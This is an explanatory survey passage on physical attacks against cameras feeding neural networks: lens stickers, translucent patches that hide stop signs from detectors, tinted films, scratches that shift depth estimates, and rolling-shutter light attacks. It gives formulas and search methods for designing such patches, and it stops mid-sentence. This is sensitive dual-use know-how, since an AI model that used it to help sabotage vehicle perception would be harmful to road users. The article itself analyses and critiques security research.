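# Attacks on the Camera Itself: Lens Stickers, Rolling-Shutter Light Attacks and Defences

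## How does a camera form an image, and where can an attacker interfere?

Cars, security systems, phones and robots use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images. Such a network is a program that has learned from many example pictures to turn an array of pixel values into a description, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian, lower left". Those values are its only information about the scene, so an attacker can leave the objects alone and corrupt their image as it forms. The attacker might put a sticker on the lens or scratch it, time a light around how the sensor reads out its rows, or interfere with the electronics and software further inside. The effectiveness of these attacks depends on how the camera works.

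### From the scene to the network

Light from the scene passes through the protective cover, if the camera has one, and then through one or more lenses, which focus the rays from each point of the scene onto one point of the sensor. Those rays cross a fairly wide patch of glass on the way, so a small opaque dot on the outer surface blocks only part of the light bound for any one pixel, but does so for a whole neighbourhood of pixels. The dot appears in the image as a blurred, translucent spot. A mark on the lens can therefore tint or dim a region of the image, but it cannot add sharp detail there. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) had to work within this limit in *Adversarial camera stickers*, when they made the first lens sticker designed to fool a network.

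The image sensor, a grid of photodiodes, sits behind the lenses. Each photodiode converts incoming light into electric charge and usually supplies one pixel. Photodiodes measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters. Most sensors use the Bayer pattern, in which every block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. A readout circuit then turns each charge into a number. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, give 1,024 possible values for a typical phone sensor and up to 16,384 for a larger camera. Once a photodiode holds all the charge it can, it is saturated, and further light makes no difference to the picture.

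The raw sensor readings go to the image signal processor (ISP), which turns them into a finished image. It subtracts the small value that the sensor produces even in darkness, fills in dead pixels and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. Each pixel's filter admits only one colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This means two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. The ISP also estimates the colour of the illumination and divides it out, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. Then it compresses the brightness range, reduces noise and resizes the result. Makers keep many of these algorithms secret and vary their order. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) puts noise reduction before the correction for illumination, while Delbracio and colleagues put it near the end.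 The same disturbance at the lens can therefore look different on two cameras. Because the ISP often estimates the illumination from the picture itself, a strong coloured light in one corner may shift the colours everywhere else.

Many cameras also merge several exposures taken in quick succession into one image that shows both dark and bright areas, a process called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) fusion. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process with pulsed light in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. The finished image then goes to the neural network. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the cameras of self-driving cars, describes systems in which software later in the pipeline uses one image to set the exposure of the next.

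### Exposure and the two kinds of shutter

Exposure time is how long each pixel collects light for one image. A longer exposure gives a brighter, less noisy picture, but too long an exposure saturates pixels or blurs moving objects. Automatic exposure balances these effects by measuring the brightness of the scene and adjusting the exposure time and the gain, which is the electronic amplification of the signal. This hinders the crudest attack, blinding the camera with a strong light. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, point out that the glare forces a large exposure adjustment, which a simple monitor can detect. In bright surroundings, the glare may also cover only one area and leave much of the picture usable.

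A sensor with a global shutter exposes all its pixels at the same time. It then has to store every pixel's charge until the readout circuit gets to it, and the extra memory makes the chip larger and more expensive. Most consumer cameras use a rolling shutter instead, in which the rows of pixels start and stop collecting light one after another. The delay between one row and the next is the row readout time. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, write the timing down as a formula. If the first row starts at time t₀, then row number y starts at

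t₀ + (y − 1) · tᵣ

and stops tₑ later, where tᵣ is the row readout time and tₑ the exposure time.

If a sensor has 1,000 rows and reads them 20 microseconds apart, the last row starts about 20 milliseconds after the first. At 30 frames per second, a frame lasts 33 milliseconds, so the top and bottom of the picture show the scene at noticeably different moments. This makes fast-moving objects look slanted. Dimmed LED lamps, which switch on and off rapidly, can leave horizontal bands.

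A very short flash during the frame brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that instant. With an exposure time of 1 millisecond, that is about 50 rows (1 millisecond divided by 20 microseconds), and the picture shows a bright band one twentieth of its height. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the band covers about 500 rows but is fainter, because each row also collects ten times as much ordinary light. On a global shutter, the flash would brighten every row equally, or none if it fell between two exposures. A lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to notice can therefore put stripes into a rolling-shutter image, and short exposures make those stripes sharper.

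### What the network outputs, and how an attacker changes it

A classifier is a function f that takes an image's pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many of the experiments, has 1,000 labels, including five for kinds of turtle. A classifier trained on ImageNet picks one of these labels even when the image shows nothing on the list.

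An object detector handles scenes that contain many objects. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. It can fail in more ways than a classifier because it can miss an object, put a box where there is nothing, or attach the wrong label to a well-placed box. Researchers often grade detectors by average precision (AP), which combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are correct. An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which altered road signs failed to fool the detectors of the day, although the same group later extended its method to a detector.

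An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network's output f(x + r) equal to a label they chose. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. Random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of the answers correct, while designed changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The pattern of the change matters more than its size, which is a reason to expect more harm from a designed lens sticker than from the same amount of dirt.

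Nobody has settled why networks have this weakness. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists three candidate explanations. The easiest to picture is that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes, each pushing the same way, add up to a large one. Theoretical work continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

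An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one chosen wrong answer, and untargeted if any error will do. Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate change for each image, but a sticker on a lens stays the same while the pictures change. It has to act as a universal perturbation, a single alteration v that causes errors on many different images, so that f(x + v) differs from f(x) for most x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that these exist. A single pattern that altered no pixel by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250, changed the label of 78% to 94% of unseen test images, depending on which of six classifiers they attacked. Those figures don't carry over to lenses, because the patterns were digital, with a free choice of value at every pixel, whereas a mark on a lens can produce only soft blobs.

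Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal workings and can calculate which small change does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the network's outputs or design the attack on a substitute network and hope it carries over. It may not carry over well. Szegedy and colleagues tested six small digit classifiers and found that examples made for one produced error rates of 2% to 87% in another. Attacks through the camera also involve knowledge of the camera, such as its focal length or row readout time, and an attacker may know about the camera but not the network, or the reverse.

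Even a white-box attack computed for one fixed picture tends to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which optimises an attack over many random viewpoints, lighting levels or timings so that it still works in real conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For an altered input x′, they maximise the average of log P(target | t(x′)) over random transformations t, minus a penalty for visible difference from the original. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs and their baseball an espresso in 59%. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the input. For an attack that uses a flickering lamp, the random conditions include when the camera starts its exposure, which the attacker cannot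 control.

### Where each attack enters the chain

Most physical attacks alter the object being filmed. In the best-known case, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier they had trained themselves mistook it for a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Stickers on a sign affect every passing camera whose network is vulnerable, but only while the sign is in view, whereas a sticker on a lens affects everything that one camera records, including objects the attacker has never been near. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that defenders therefore have to inspect each vehicle's optics as well as the roadside.

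Stickers, scratches and add-on lenses alter the light before it reaches the sensor. The attacker needs physical access to the camera, but only once. He and colleagues assume that the attacker reaches the camera while the car is parked or being serviced, and cannot adjust the mark afterwards. Li and colleagues worked in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full access to the target model. He and colleagues assume the attacker has only approximate camera specifications, knowledge of the type of model, and the outputs of a substitute network.

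Timed light acts at the sensor. The attacker never has to touch the camera, but the light must be running when the camera captures the image. Sayles and colleagues shone the light on the object, whereas Köhler and colleagues aimed it at the camera, which requires a clear line of sight and reasonable aim. Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot watch the camera's video and so cannot choose where in the picture the disturbance lands. Domeke and colleagues list rolling-shutter attacks among those that need measurements of the particular target camera, but Köhler and colleagues report that theirs works without them, though less predictably.

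Surveys classify these light attacks differently. Guesmi and colleagues put them under manipulation of the imaging device, saying that the attacker modifies the camera, but Sayles and colleagues did not modify it. The survey by He and colleagues groups them with projector and laser attacks. Kühr and colleagues classify them as attacks on the sensor, which seems the better choice for thinking about defences because the stripes arise in the row-by-row readout wherever the lamp is.

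Further inside the camera, the methods are more varied and access is mostly harder to get. Sound can shake a movable lens. Electromagnetic waves can induce false signals in a sensor's wiring, which acts as an antenna. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on sensors of all kinds, found that this usually works only at short range, with bulky equipment and prior knowledge of the frequencies the wiring responds to. An attacker who reaches the cable behind the sensor can feed in false image data, but Kühr and colleagues estimate that this takes a group of experts with special hardware, within ten centimetres of the target. Other attacks target the processing. One kind hides a pattern that appears only after the system shrinks the image. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes another that fooled a classifier behind one specific ISP but left other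 ISPs unaffected. Researchers have studied this part of the chain much less. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues sorted, fifteen concern the lens and sensor, five the ISP stage, and none the colour filters.

| Attack | Where it enters | Access the attacker needs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on an object | The scene | Reach the object once | Every camera that views the object |
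| Sticker, scratch or extra lens | Cover or lens | Touch the camera once | Images from one camera |
| Timed light on the scene | Sensor exposure and readout | Control of a lamp near the object | Rolling-shutter cameras that view the lit object |
| Timed light at the camera | Sensor exposure and readout | Line of sight while the attack lasts | The camera in the beam |
| Sound or electromagnetic waves | Movable lens, sensor wiring | Usually close range while the attack lasts | Cameras that respond to the signal |
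| False data on the cable | Link between sensor and ISP | Contact with the hardware | One camera |
| Patterns aimed at the processing | ISP or image scaling | A crafted picture in view, or prior access to the software | Systems that process images in the same way |

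## Can a sticker on the lens make a network misread what it sees?

A sticker on the lens can make a network misread what it sees in the laboratory. Li and colleagues printed six small coloured dots on a transparent sticker, put it over a camera lens and filmed a computer keyboard from many angles. An ImageNet classifier labelled the keyboard a computer mouse in 548 of 1,000 frames. Other researchers later used lens stickers to hide stop signs from object detectors. How well these attacks would work on a moving car is less clear, because the tests were small and some of the most quoted figures come from simulations.

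### Why a small dot makes a large, faint blur

A dot on the glass shows up as a soft spot because neighbouring pixels receive their light through wide, overlapping patches of the lens. Shrinking the dot makes the spot much fainter but only slightly narrower. Suppose the bundle of rays bound for each pixel is a circle 2 millimetres wide where it crosses the outer glass, and the dot is 0.5 millimetres wide. A bundle that contains the whole dot loses (0.5/2)² of its light, or about 6%. The dot touches every bundle whose centre lies within 1.25 millimetres of its own, so the blur corresponds to a circle of glass 2.5 millimetres wide. A dot half as wide blocks a quarter as much light, about 1.6%, but its blur still corresponds to a circle 2.25 millimetres wide, which is only a tenth narrower.

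Li and colleagues saw the same thing when they photographed a scene through red dots of four sizes. Below a certain size, shrinking the dot made its spot in the image more transparent but no narrower. Finer printing therefore doesn't help the attacker, who can mainly vary the positions and colours of the spots.

### The alpha-blending model

To design a pattern on a computer, the attacker needs a formula for what a dot does to a picture. Li and colleagues used alpha blending, which mixes two colours at each pixel by a weight alpha. If x(i, j) is the original colour of the pixel in row i and column j, and γ is the colour of the dot as the camera sees it, the new colour is

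(1 − α(i, j)) · x(i, j) + α(i, j) · γ

The weight α is largest at the centre of the spot and fades towards its edge:

α(i, j) = α_max · exp(−d(i, j)^β)

d(i, j) = [(i − i_c)² + (j − j_c)²] / r²

Here (i_c, j_c) is the centre of the spot, r is its effective radius in pixels and α_max is its maximum opacity. The exponent β controls how abruptly the spot ends, from a gradual fade when β is small to a hard-edged disc when β is very large.

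Li and colleagues illustrate the model with α_max = 0.3, β = 1 and r = 40. With these values, a red dot with γ = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) would tint a light grey pixel whose red, green and blue values are (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) on a scale from 0 to 1. At the centre of the spot, d is 0 and α is 0.3, so the new red value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83 and the new green and blue values are 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, which makes the pixel pink. Forty pixels from the centre, d is 1 and α falls to 0.3/e, or about 0.11, which gives (0.81, 0.72, 0.72). At eighty pixels, α is about 0.005 and the pixel is practically unchanged. Li and colleagues searched for dot positions on pictures 224 pixels wide, where a spot with this radius would span about a third of the width.

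For several dots, the formula runs once per dot, on the picture that the previous dot has already altered. In the formula, each dot weakens the contrast of the scene behind it, through the factor 1 − α, and adds a fixed amount of its own colour. A real dot emits no light, so that amount can't really be fixed, and Li and colleagues say the approximation needs sufficient lighting. They did not test it at night.

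The formula is also smooth. A slight shift of a dot changes every pixel slightly, so a computer can calculate which direction of movement would most increase the classifier's error.

### How Li and colleagues found a pattern

For comparison, Li and colleagues let a computer search freely for the most harmful colour, size and opacity of dots, without printing the result. The pattern it found made the classifier label 83% of the street signs in the ImageNet test set "projector". But the pattern was far too opaque to escape notice, and it needed bright colours that a transparent sticker cannot produce.

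They therefore started from dots they had printed. They photographed a scene twice without moving the camera, once through a clean lens and once through a single dot, and adjusted the formula until it turned the first photograph into a close match for the second. They measured the match by structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two pictures are. The adjustment needs a good first guess at the dot's position, because if the simulated dot doesn't overlap the real one at all, moving it a little doesn't change the score, and there is no way to tell which direction to move it.

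Li and colleagues repeated this with 50 dots of different colours. That gave them a single radius, peak opacity and rate of fading that suited all the dots, and a rule for converting a printed colour into the colour the camera records. They then placed single simulated dots at random on pictures and kept the ten colours that most often made a classifier go wrong. After that, they only had to choose each dot's position and which of the ten colours it had.

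They optimised each sticker to turn one class of object into one other class, for instance keyboards into mice. Write y for the right label, y′ for the label the attacker wants, and π(x) for photograph x with the dots added. The computer looks for the dots that maximise

L = Σ [ ℓ(f(π(x)), y) − ℓ(f(π(x)), y′) ]

where the sum runs over many photographs of the object, and the loss ℓ is large when the network f gives a label a low probability. The first term grows as the network loses confidence in "keyboard", and the second shrinks as it gains confidence in "mouse". About 1,000 ImageNet photographs of keyboards went into the sum for the keyboard sticker. One pattern has to work on all of them, which makes it a universal perturbation for keyboards, though not for other objects. The variety among the photographs also does some of the work of expectation over transformation, since they show keyboards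 at different angles and distances and in different light.

The search for positions and colours is greedy. Li and colleagues laid a grid of 45 by 45 possible centres over the picture, which with ten colours gives 20,250 options for each dot. Trying every combination of six dots would take about 7 × 10²⁵ trials, so the computer chooses one dot at a time. It tries all 20,250 options for the first dot, keeps the best, then does the same for each remaining dot with the earlier ones in place. It then repeats the search over all the dots until L stops improving. This can miss a better combination, but it is fast enough to run. Finally, the computer calculates the gradient of L, the direction in which a small shift raises L fastest, and uses it to move each dot slightly off its grid point. The colours stay the same because there are only ten to choose from.

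The attack is white-box, but only its final refinement requires access to the network's internals. The greedy part uses only the network's score for each label, as do the later black-box attacks.

### What the stickers did to a classifier

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, first by adding six simulated dots to photographs from the ImageNet test set. A pattern meant to turn keyboards into mice reduced accuracy on keyboards from 85% to 48%, and the classifier labelled 36% of them "mouse", up from none. A pattern meant to turn street signs into guitar picks succeeded for 34% of the photographs and reduced accuracy from 64% to 32%. Across 50 randomly chosen classes, each paired with a random target, the classifier chose the target an average of 31% of the time.

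The attack works better with more dots. In simulation, one dot made the network label 27.9% of keyboard photographs as "mouse", five dots 34.2% and ten dots 49.6%. The 49.6% figure is a digital result for one pair of classes, but readers can easily mistake it for the success rate of a real sticker because the paper's abstract gives it directly after describing physical stickers. Li and colleagues printed stickers with only six dots because more would have been too noticeable.

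The physical test used a camera with stickers on it to record five videos of the object, each 1,000 frames long, from different angles and distances.

| Object filmed | Chosen wrong answer | Frames with that answer | Frames classified correctly | Frames with another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
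| Stop sign | Envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |

Over all 5,000 frames, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 52.5% and the right one in 26.7%.

Li and colleagues give no figures for the same objects filmed through a clean lens, so how many errors the stickers caused is unknown. Even without any dots, ResNet-50 misclassified a third of the street signs in the test set. The number of frames given the wrong label that the attackers chose is better evidence, because a network with 1,000 possible labels would hardly label a stop sign a guitar pick in 605 frames by accident. The keyboard results are less striking because a keyboard has a space bar and people often photograph keyboards with a mouse beside them.

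The physical stickers also did better than the simulated ones, with 55% against 36% for keyboards and mice, probably because the video shows one keyboard while the test set shows many different ones. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 5,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 5,000 photographs. The experiment covers three kinds of object and one classifier.

### Hiding stop signs from an object detector

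A car needs a detector more than a classifier, and a detector is harder to fool. It considers thousands of candidate boxes across the image, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to suppress every box that would reveal it, wherever the sign appears. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) tried to do this while still letting the detector find everything else. A camera that missed only stop signs might stay in use, because the fault would be less obvious than if it detected nothing.

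Their patch consists of several blurry ovals. They used a computer to choose each oval's position, size, slant and colour, and again simulated the effect on the picture with alpha blending. Unlike Li and colleagues, they set the opacity and fading by hand rather than fitting them to photographs. They attacked YOLOv5, a fast detector released in 2020, with full access to its internal workings.

The computer adjusts the ovals to minimise a weighted sum of four quantities:

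ℓ_total = 0.74 · ℓ_target + 0.15 · ℓ_IoU + 0.10 · ℓ_others + 0.01 · ℓ_print

ℓ_target is the detector's confidence in a stop sign. YOLOv5 divides the picture into a grid and gives each cell two kinds of score, one for the presence of any object and one for each class. The attack multiplies the object score by the stop-sign score. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, well above the threshold of 0.4 that Zolfi and colleagues used for reporting a detection. If the patch brings both down to 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the sign disappears from the output. In preliminary experiments, minimising either score alone did not work well enough.

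ℓ_IoU measures how well the predicted box fits the sign. IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of one third. Lowering this value pushes the predicted boxes off the sign, so that even a stop sign the detector does report may be in the wrong place.

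ℓ_others protects the other classes. It is the average change in the detector's confidence in each of them between the clean and the altered picture. If the patch lowers the confidence for a car from 0.9 to 0.7, the car contributes 0.2. ℓ_print penalises colours that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce, by measuring how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest printable one.

The first and third quantities conflict, because almost anything that obscures stop signs also obscures cars. The weights, chosen by a systematic search, favour hiding the sign by more than seven to one.

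Zolfi and colleagues collected about 1,750 road images with stop signs from three public datasets. They optimised the patch on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, so the test used streets the patch had not been optimised on. With a simulated patch of eight ovals and a peak opacity of 0.4, the detector's average precision (AP) for stop signs fell from 95.17% to 52.7%. AP for the other classes was 82.69%, about ten points lower than with eight randomly placed and coloured ovals.

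The 82.69% measures how closely YOLOv5's detections under attack matched its detections on the clean images. The test dataset has labels only for traffic signs, so Zolfi and colleagues used the clean-image detections as the correct answers for cars, people and the other classes. The clean score for those classes is therefore 100% by construction.

Stronger patches hide more signs and do more damage elsewhere. With eight ovals, changing the peak opacity had these effects on AP:

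| Peak opacity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP for stop signs | 93.9% | 70.1% | 51.8% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| AP for other classes | 98.3% | 88.3% | 81.9% | 78.8% | 70.5% |

At an opacity of 0.1, which would be the hardest to notice, the patch has almost no effect. Adding ovals also strengthens the attack. The AP for stop signs was 91.15% with three ovals, 65.01% with seven and 47.9% with fifteen, by which point the AP for the other classes had dropped to 72.49%.

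The patch also worked on detectors it was not designed for. AP for stop signs fell from 94.31% to 54.53% on Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different structure, and from 81.54% to 57.36% on the older YOLOv2. AP for other classes fell by eight points on Faster R-CNN and four on YOLOv2. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses might therefore succeed with a patch designed for a different one.

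### The physical test of the Translucent Patch

Zolfi and colleagues then printed the patch, put it on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen playing the test videos. They counted how many objects the detector found through the clean lens but missed when something was on the lens.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
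| Random patch | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random patch is the most useful comparison here, and Li and colleagues had no equivalent. Eight blobs in arbitrary places hid a fifth of the stop signs, so about half of the optimised patch's effect comes from just having blobs on the lens. The other half comes from the design, which adds nearly 22 percentage points to the missed stop signs but only about two to the missed objects of other kinds. Still, with the optimised patch the camera misses more than a fifth of the cars, people and traffic lights it would otherwise have found, and somebody might notice.

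The physical figure of 42.27% and the digital fall in AP of 42.47 points, which Zolfi and colleagues set side by side, measure different things. The first is the share of signs missed at a single confidence threshold, while the second is a drop in a score that covers all thresholds and also counts false detections. The two numbers are close by coincidence, which doesn't show that the simulation predicted the physical result to within a fraction of a percent.

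The camera had a real sticker on its lens, but it filmed recorded road videos on a screen. This made the test repeatable, since the same videos could run with each patch, and it also made the attack easier. A screen stays at one distance from the camera and covers a narrow range of brightness, so the test never exposed the patch to low sun, headlights or a dark road, where the alpha-blending model is least reliable.

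Zolfi and colleagues also noticed that in most scenes the detector did eventually find the stop sign, but late, when the sign was presumably close and large in the picture. The 42.27% therefore doesn't mean that four in ten signs were never detected. Late detection can still be dangerous because it leaves a car less time to brake.

### The coloured films on a Tesla

*The Translucent Patch* also includes a demonstration on a real car. Zolfi and colleagues covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with a cyan film, and the car's screen showed a red traffic light as green. When they used a red film, the car did not detect a stop sign.

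These were plain, single-colour films made without the optimisation. Ordinary colour filtering probably explains both results. A cyan film absorbs red light and lets green and blue through, which removes the main evidence that a lamp is red. A red film turns the whole scene red, including the white letters and border of a stop sign, so the sign loses much of its contrast with its surroundings.

The demonstration shows that a commercial driver-assistance system kept interpreting a heavily tinted picture. It provides little evidence about the optimised patch, which Zolfi and colleagues tested only in simulation and on the webcam. They also did not report how often the films worked. In their webcam test, plain films made YOLOv5 miss more than 80% of all other objects, an effect they compare to blocking the lens completely. If the films had affected the Tesla's network in the same way, a driver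 would probably have seen cars and lane markings vanish from the display.

### Attacks that use only the network's scores

Li et al. and Zolfi et al. needed access to a network's internal workings to design their stickers. Two later attacks use only the network's outputs, and both simplify the sticker so there are fewer possible designs to search.

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Color Film*, returned to the single-colour film but used a search to choose its properties. Their film covers the whole lens and varies only in colour and intensity. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue and four levels of intensity, there are about 67 million possible films. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a random collection of films, applies each to the picture and measures the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It replaces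 the films that leave the classifier most confident with new random ones, and mixes and mutates the properties of the rest. It stops as soon as one film changes the label.

In Hu and Shi's simulation, films chosen by an algorithm made ResNet-50 misclassify 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had originally classified correctly. This success rate is much higher than any Li and colleagues achieved, but the task was easier because any wrong answer counted as a success and the algorithm could choose a new film for every photograph. An attacker with a real camera has to pick one film and leave it on the lens. Hu and Shi came closer to that situation when they applied 27 fixed films of medium intensity to 50,000 photographs. The most harmful film, a magenta one, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points, to 49.27%.

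Some errors occur because the film exploits a colour association that the network learned from its training pictures. Under a blue film, for example, the classifier mistook a mud turtle for a jellyfish, and most jellyfish pictures in ImageNet have a blue background. The attack succeeded on 15.8% of photographs at the lowest tint intensity and 92.4% at the highest, where the picture looks plainly discoloured.

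Hu and Shi's physical tests were small. Printed films changed the label in 80.77% of 26 indoor photographs and 86.67% of 105 outdoor ones. They also retrained ResNet-50 on tinted photographs, after which it classified more than 95% of tinted photographs correctly. That result may partly reflect memorisation, because the original network classified only about 86% of the untinted versions correctly and Hu and Shi don't describe a separate test set. They left object detectors for later work.

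In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues attacked a detector with a single translucent strip running from one edge of the picture to the other. They chose the strip's position, colour, width and opacity with particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts many candidate strips at once. Each candidate moves partly towards the best values it has found and partly towards the best values found by any candidate. The search's only feedback is the detector's label and its confidence.

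Tiliwalidi and colleagues attacked a version of YOLOv5 that they had trained on Chinese road signs. In simulation, a strip one tenth as wide as the picture made the detector miss or misread 40.07% of the signs at an opacity of 0.1 and 93.75% at 0.3. As with the colour film, the search started afresh for each picture. It took an average of about 343 queries to the detector at the lower opacity and about 82 at the higher.

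They then filmed signs through printed strips. Indoors, the attack succeeded in 78.16% of 1,630 frames showing two identical signs and in 96.31% of 4,772 frames showing two different ones. Outdoors, they filmed real road signs, a more realistic test than filming a screen. The outdoor success rate over 2,624 frames is uncertain because the text gives 83.31% and the comparison table gives 88.31%.

The success rates vary with distance in a way that is hard to explain. For the two identical signs indoors, the rate was 93% at 5.8 metres, 45% at 7 metres and 89% at 8.2 metres. Outdoors, viewed head-on, it fell from 100% at 5 metres to 60% at 6 metres. Perhaps the sign's position relative to the strip matters. Zolfi and colleagues used a random patch for comparison, but there was no similar test with an arbitrary strip, so we don't know how much of the success came from the optimisation.

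Tiliwalidi and colleagues report that their attack outperforms the two earlier ones, but the figures they compare measure different things. They set their 93.75% beside 49.6% for Li and colleagues, which counts only one chosen wrong answer, and 42.47% for Zolfi and colleagues, which is a fall in AP. For the physical attack by Li and colleagues, they give 73.26%, which is exactly the share of the 5,000 video frames that the classifier failed to label correctly. That figure therefore includes any errors the classifier would have made through a clean lens. Hu and Shi use the same two figures for Li and colleagues in the same way.

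The evidence for selectivity is also incomplete. In a conference version with the same title, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues say that the strip does not affect the detection of other objects, but they give no figures for those objects.

The strip also did much worse against detectors trained on COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. At an opacity of 0.5 and a width of one tenth, it succeeded for 98.53% of road signs, but for only 33.6% of COCO objects with Faster R-CNN and 44.35% with RetinaNet, another detector. Even a strip covering nine tenths of the picture succeeded at most 56% of the time. The very high success rates may therefore be due in large part to one road-sign detector, which scored only about 80% on clean pictures.

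### Disguised stickers and newer detectors

All these marks stay in the same place in every frame. Li et al. expected people to dismiss the faint spots as dust, but did not ask anyone. He et al. think a sticker is easy to expose because nobody has an innocent reason to put one on a lens. They prefer a scratch because it looks like ordinary wear.

In *AdvLensPolluter*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) disguised the sticker as mud spots, stains and raindrops, which often dirty the cameras of self-driving cars. A driver who saw the marks would have reason to clean the lens but not to suspect an attack. As in the Translucent Patch, the aim is to hide one kind of object, such as stop signs, and spare the others. They report that the patches reduced detection accuracy for the target objects by over 60%, with minimal effect on the rest, in digital and physical experiments. If that holds up, the disguise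 did not weaken the attack.

Ordinary mud on the lens also harms detection. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* tested recent detectors on simulated traffic scenes, each in a clean version and ten versions with increasing amounts of mud. Every detector lost performance, and the smaller models were more sensitive. A dirty lens is evidently still a problem for newer networks, but this mud was not designed to fool them. Most of the evidence on designed stickers comes from older networks (ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN from 2015, and YOLOv5 from 2020), so the success rates measured on them may not hold for the detectors of 2026.

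## Can a scratch or an extra lens change how far away objects appear?

A scratch or an extra lens can make a car seem metres nearer or farther than it is, while leaving it recognisable. This could affect when a vehicle brakes if it relies on camera-based distance estimates. He and colleagues tested scratch patterns on recorded driving scenes and found that the largest average shifts in the estimated distance of other vehicles were 32% towards the camera and 36% away from it. A scratch usually had much less effect on traffic it was not designed for.

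### How a network judges distance from one picture

Monocular depth estimation means working out a distance for every pixel from a single photograph. Geometry alone cannot do this, because a small car nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same picture. A network therefore also relies on regularities it learned from its training pictures, two of which are especially useful on a road.

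One is apparent size. If a car of true height H appears h pixels tall, its distance is

Z = f · H / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that appears 70 pixels tall is 15 metres away.

The other is the point where the tyres meet the road. On flat ground, a level camera at height Y sees that point y pixels below the horizon, and

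Z = f · Y / y

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the same car's tyres would appear 70 pixels below the horizon, which again gives a distance of 15 metres. This cue works for objects of unknown size, but the network must locate the object's bottom edge correctly. If something hides the lowest part of the car and the network places the contact point 10 pixels too high, the estimate rises to 17.5 metres.

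Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cue the MonoDepth network uses to estimate distance. They cut cars out of road photographs and pasted them back at other sizes and positions. When they changed only a car's vertical position, the network's distance estimate still changed accordingly, though less precisely. Changing only the car's size had no effect on the estimate.

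They also erased parts of cars. The network still detected an almost complete car when only the bottom and side edges were left, but without the bottom edge it detected the two sides as separate thin objects. It did not detect a fridge pasted onto the road until they drew a shadow under it. These results come from one network trained on one collection of pictures, so other networks may weigh the cues differently. Still, the results suggest that a bright smear across the outline of a car, or across the dark line beneath it, could do more harm than its size indicates.

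### How a scratch becomes a streak

Scratch-induced Lens Adversarial Streak Hijacking (SLASH) is an attack by He and colleagues. A scratch on the lens or its cover scatters light unevenly. In ordinary diffuse light, the effect is too weak and spread out to matter. But when a small, bright source such as a headlight or a reflection of the sun shines through the scratch, the scattered light forms a long streak in the picture. The source is often part of the vehicle whose distance the network has to estimate, so the streak tends to appear where it can distort that estimate.

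The attacker can choose the scratch but not the streak. He and colleagues therefore needed a formula to predict one from the other. They treat each scratch as a straight line on the cover,

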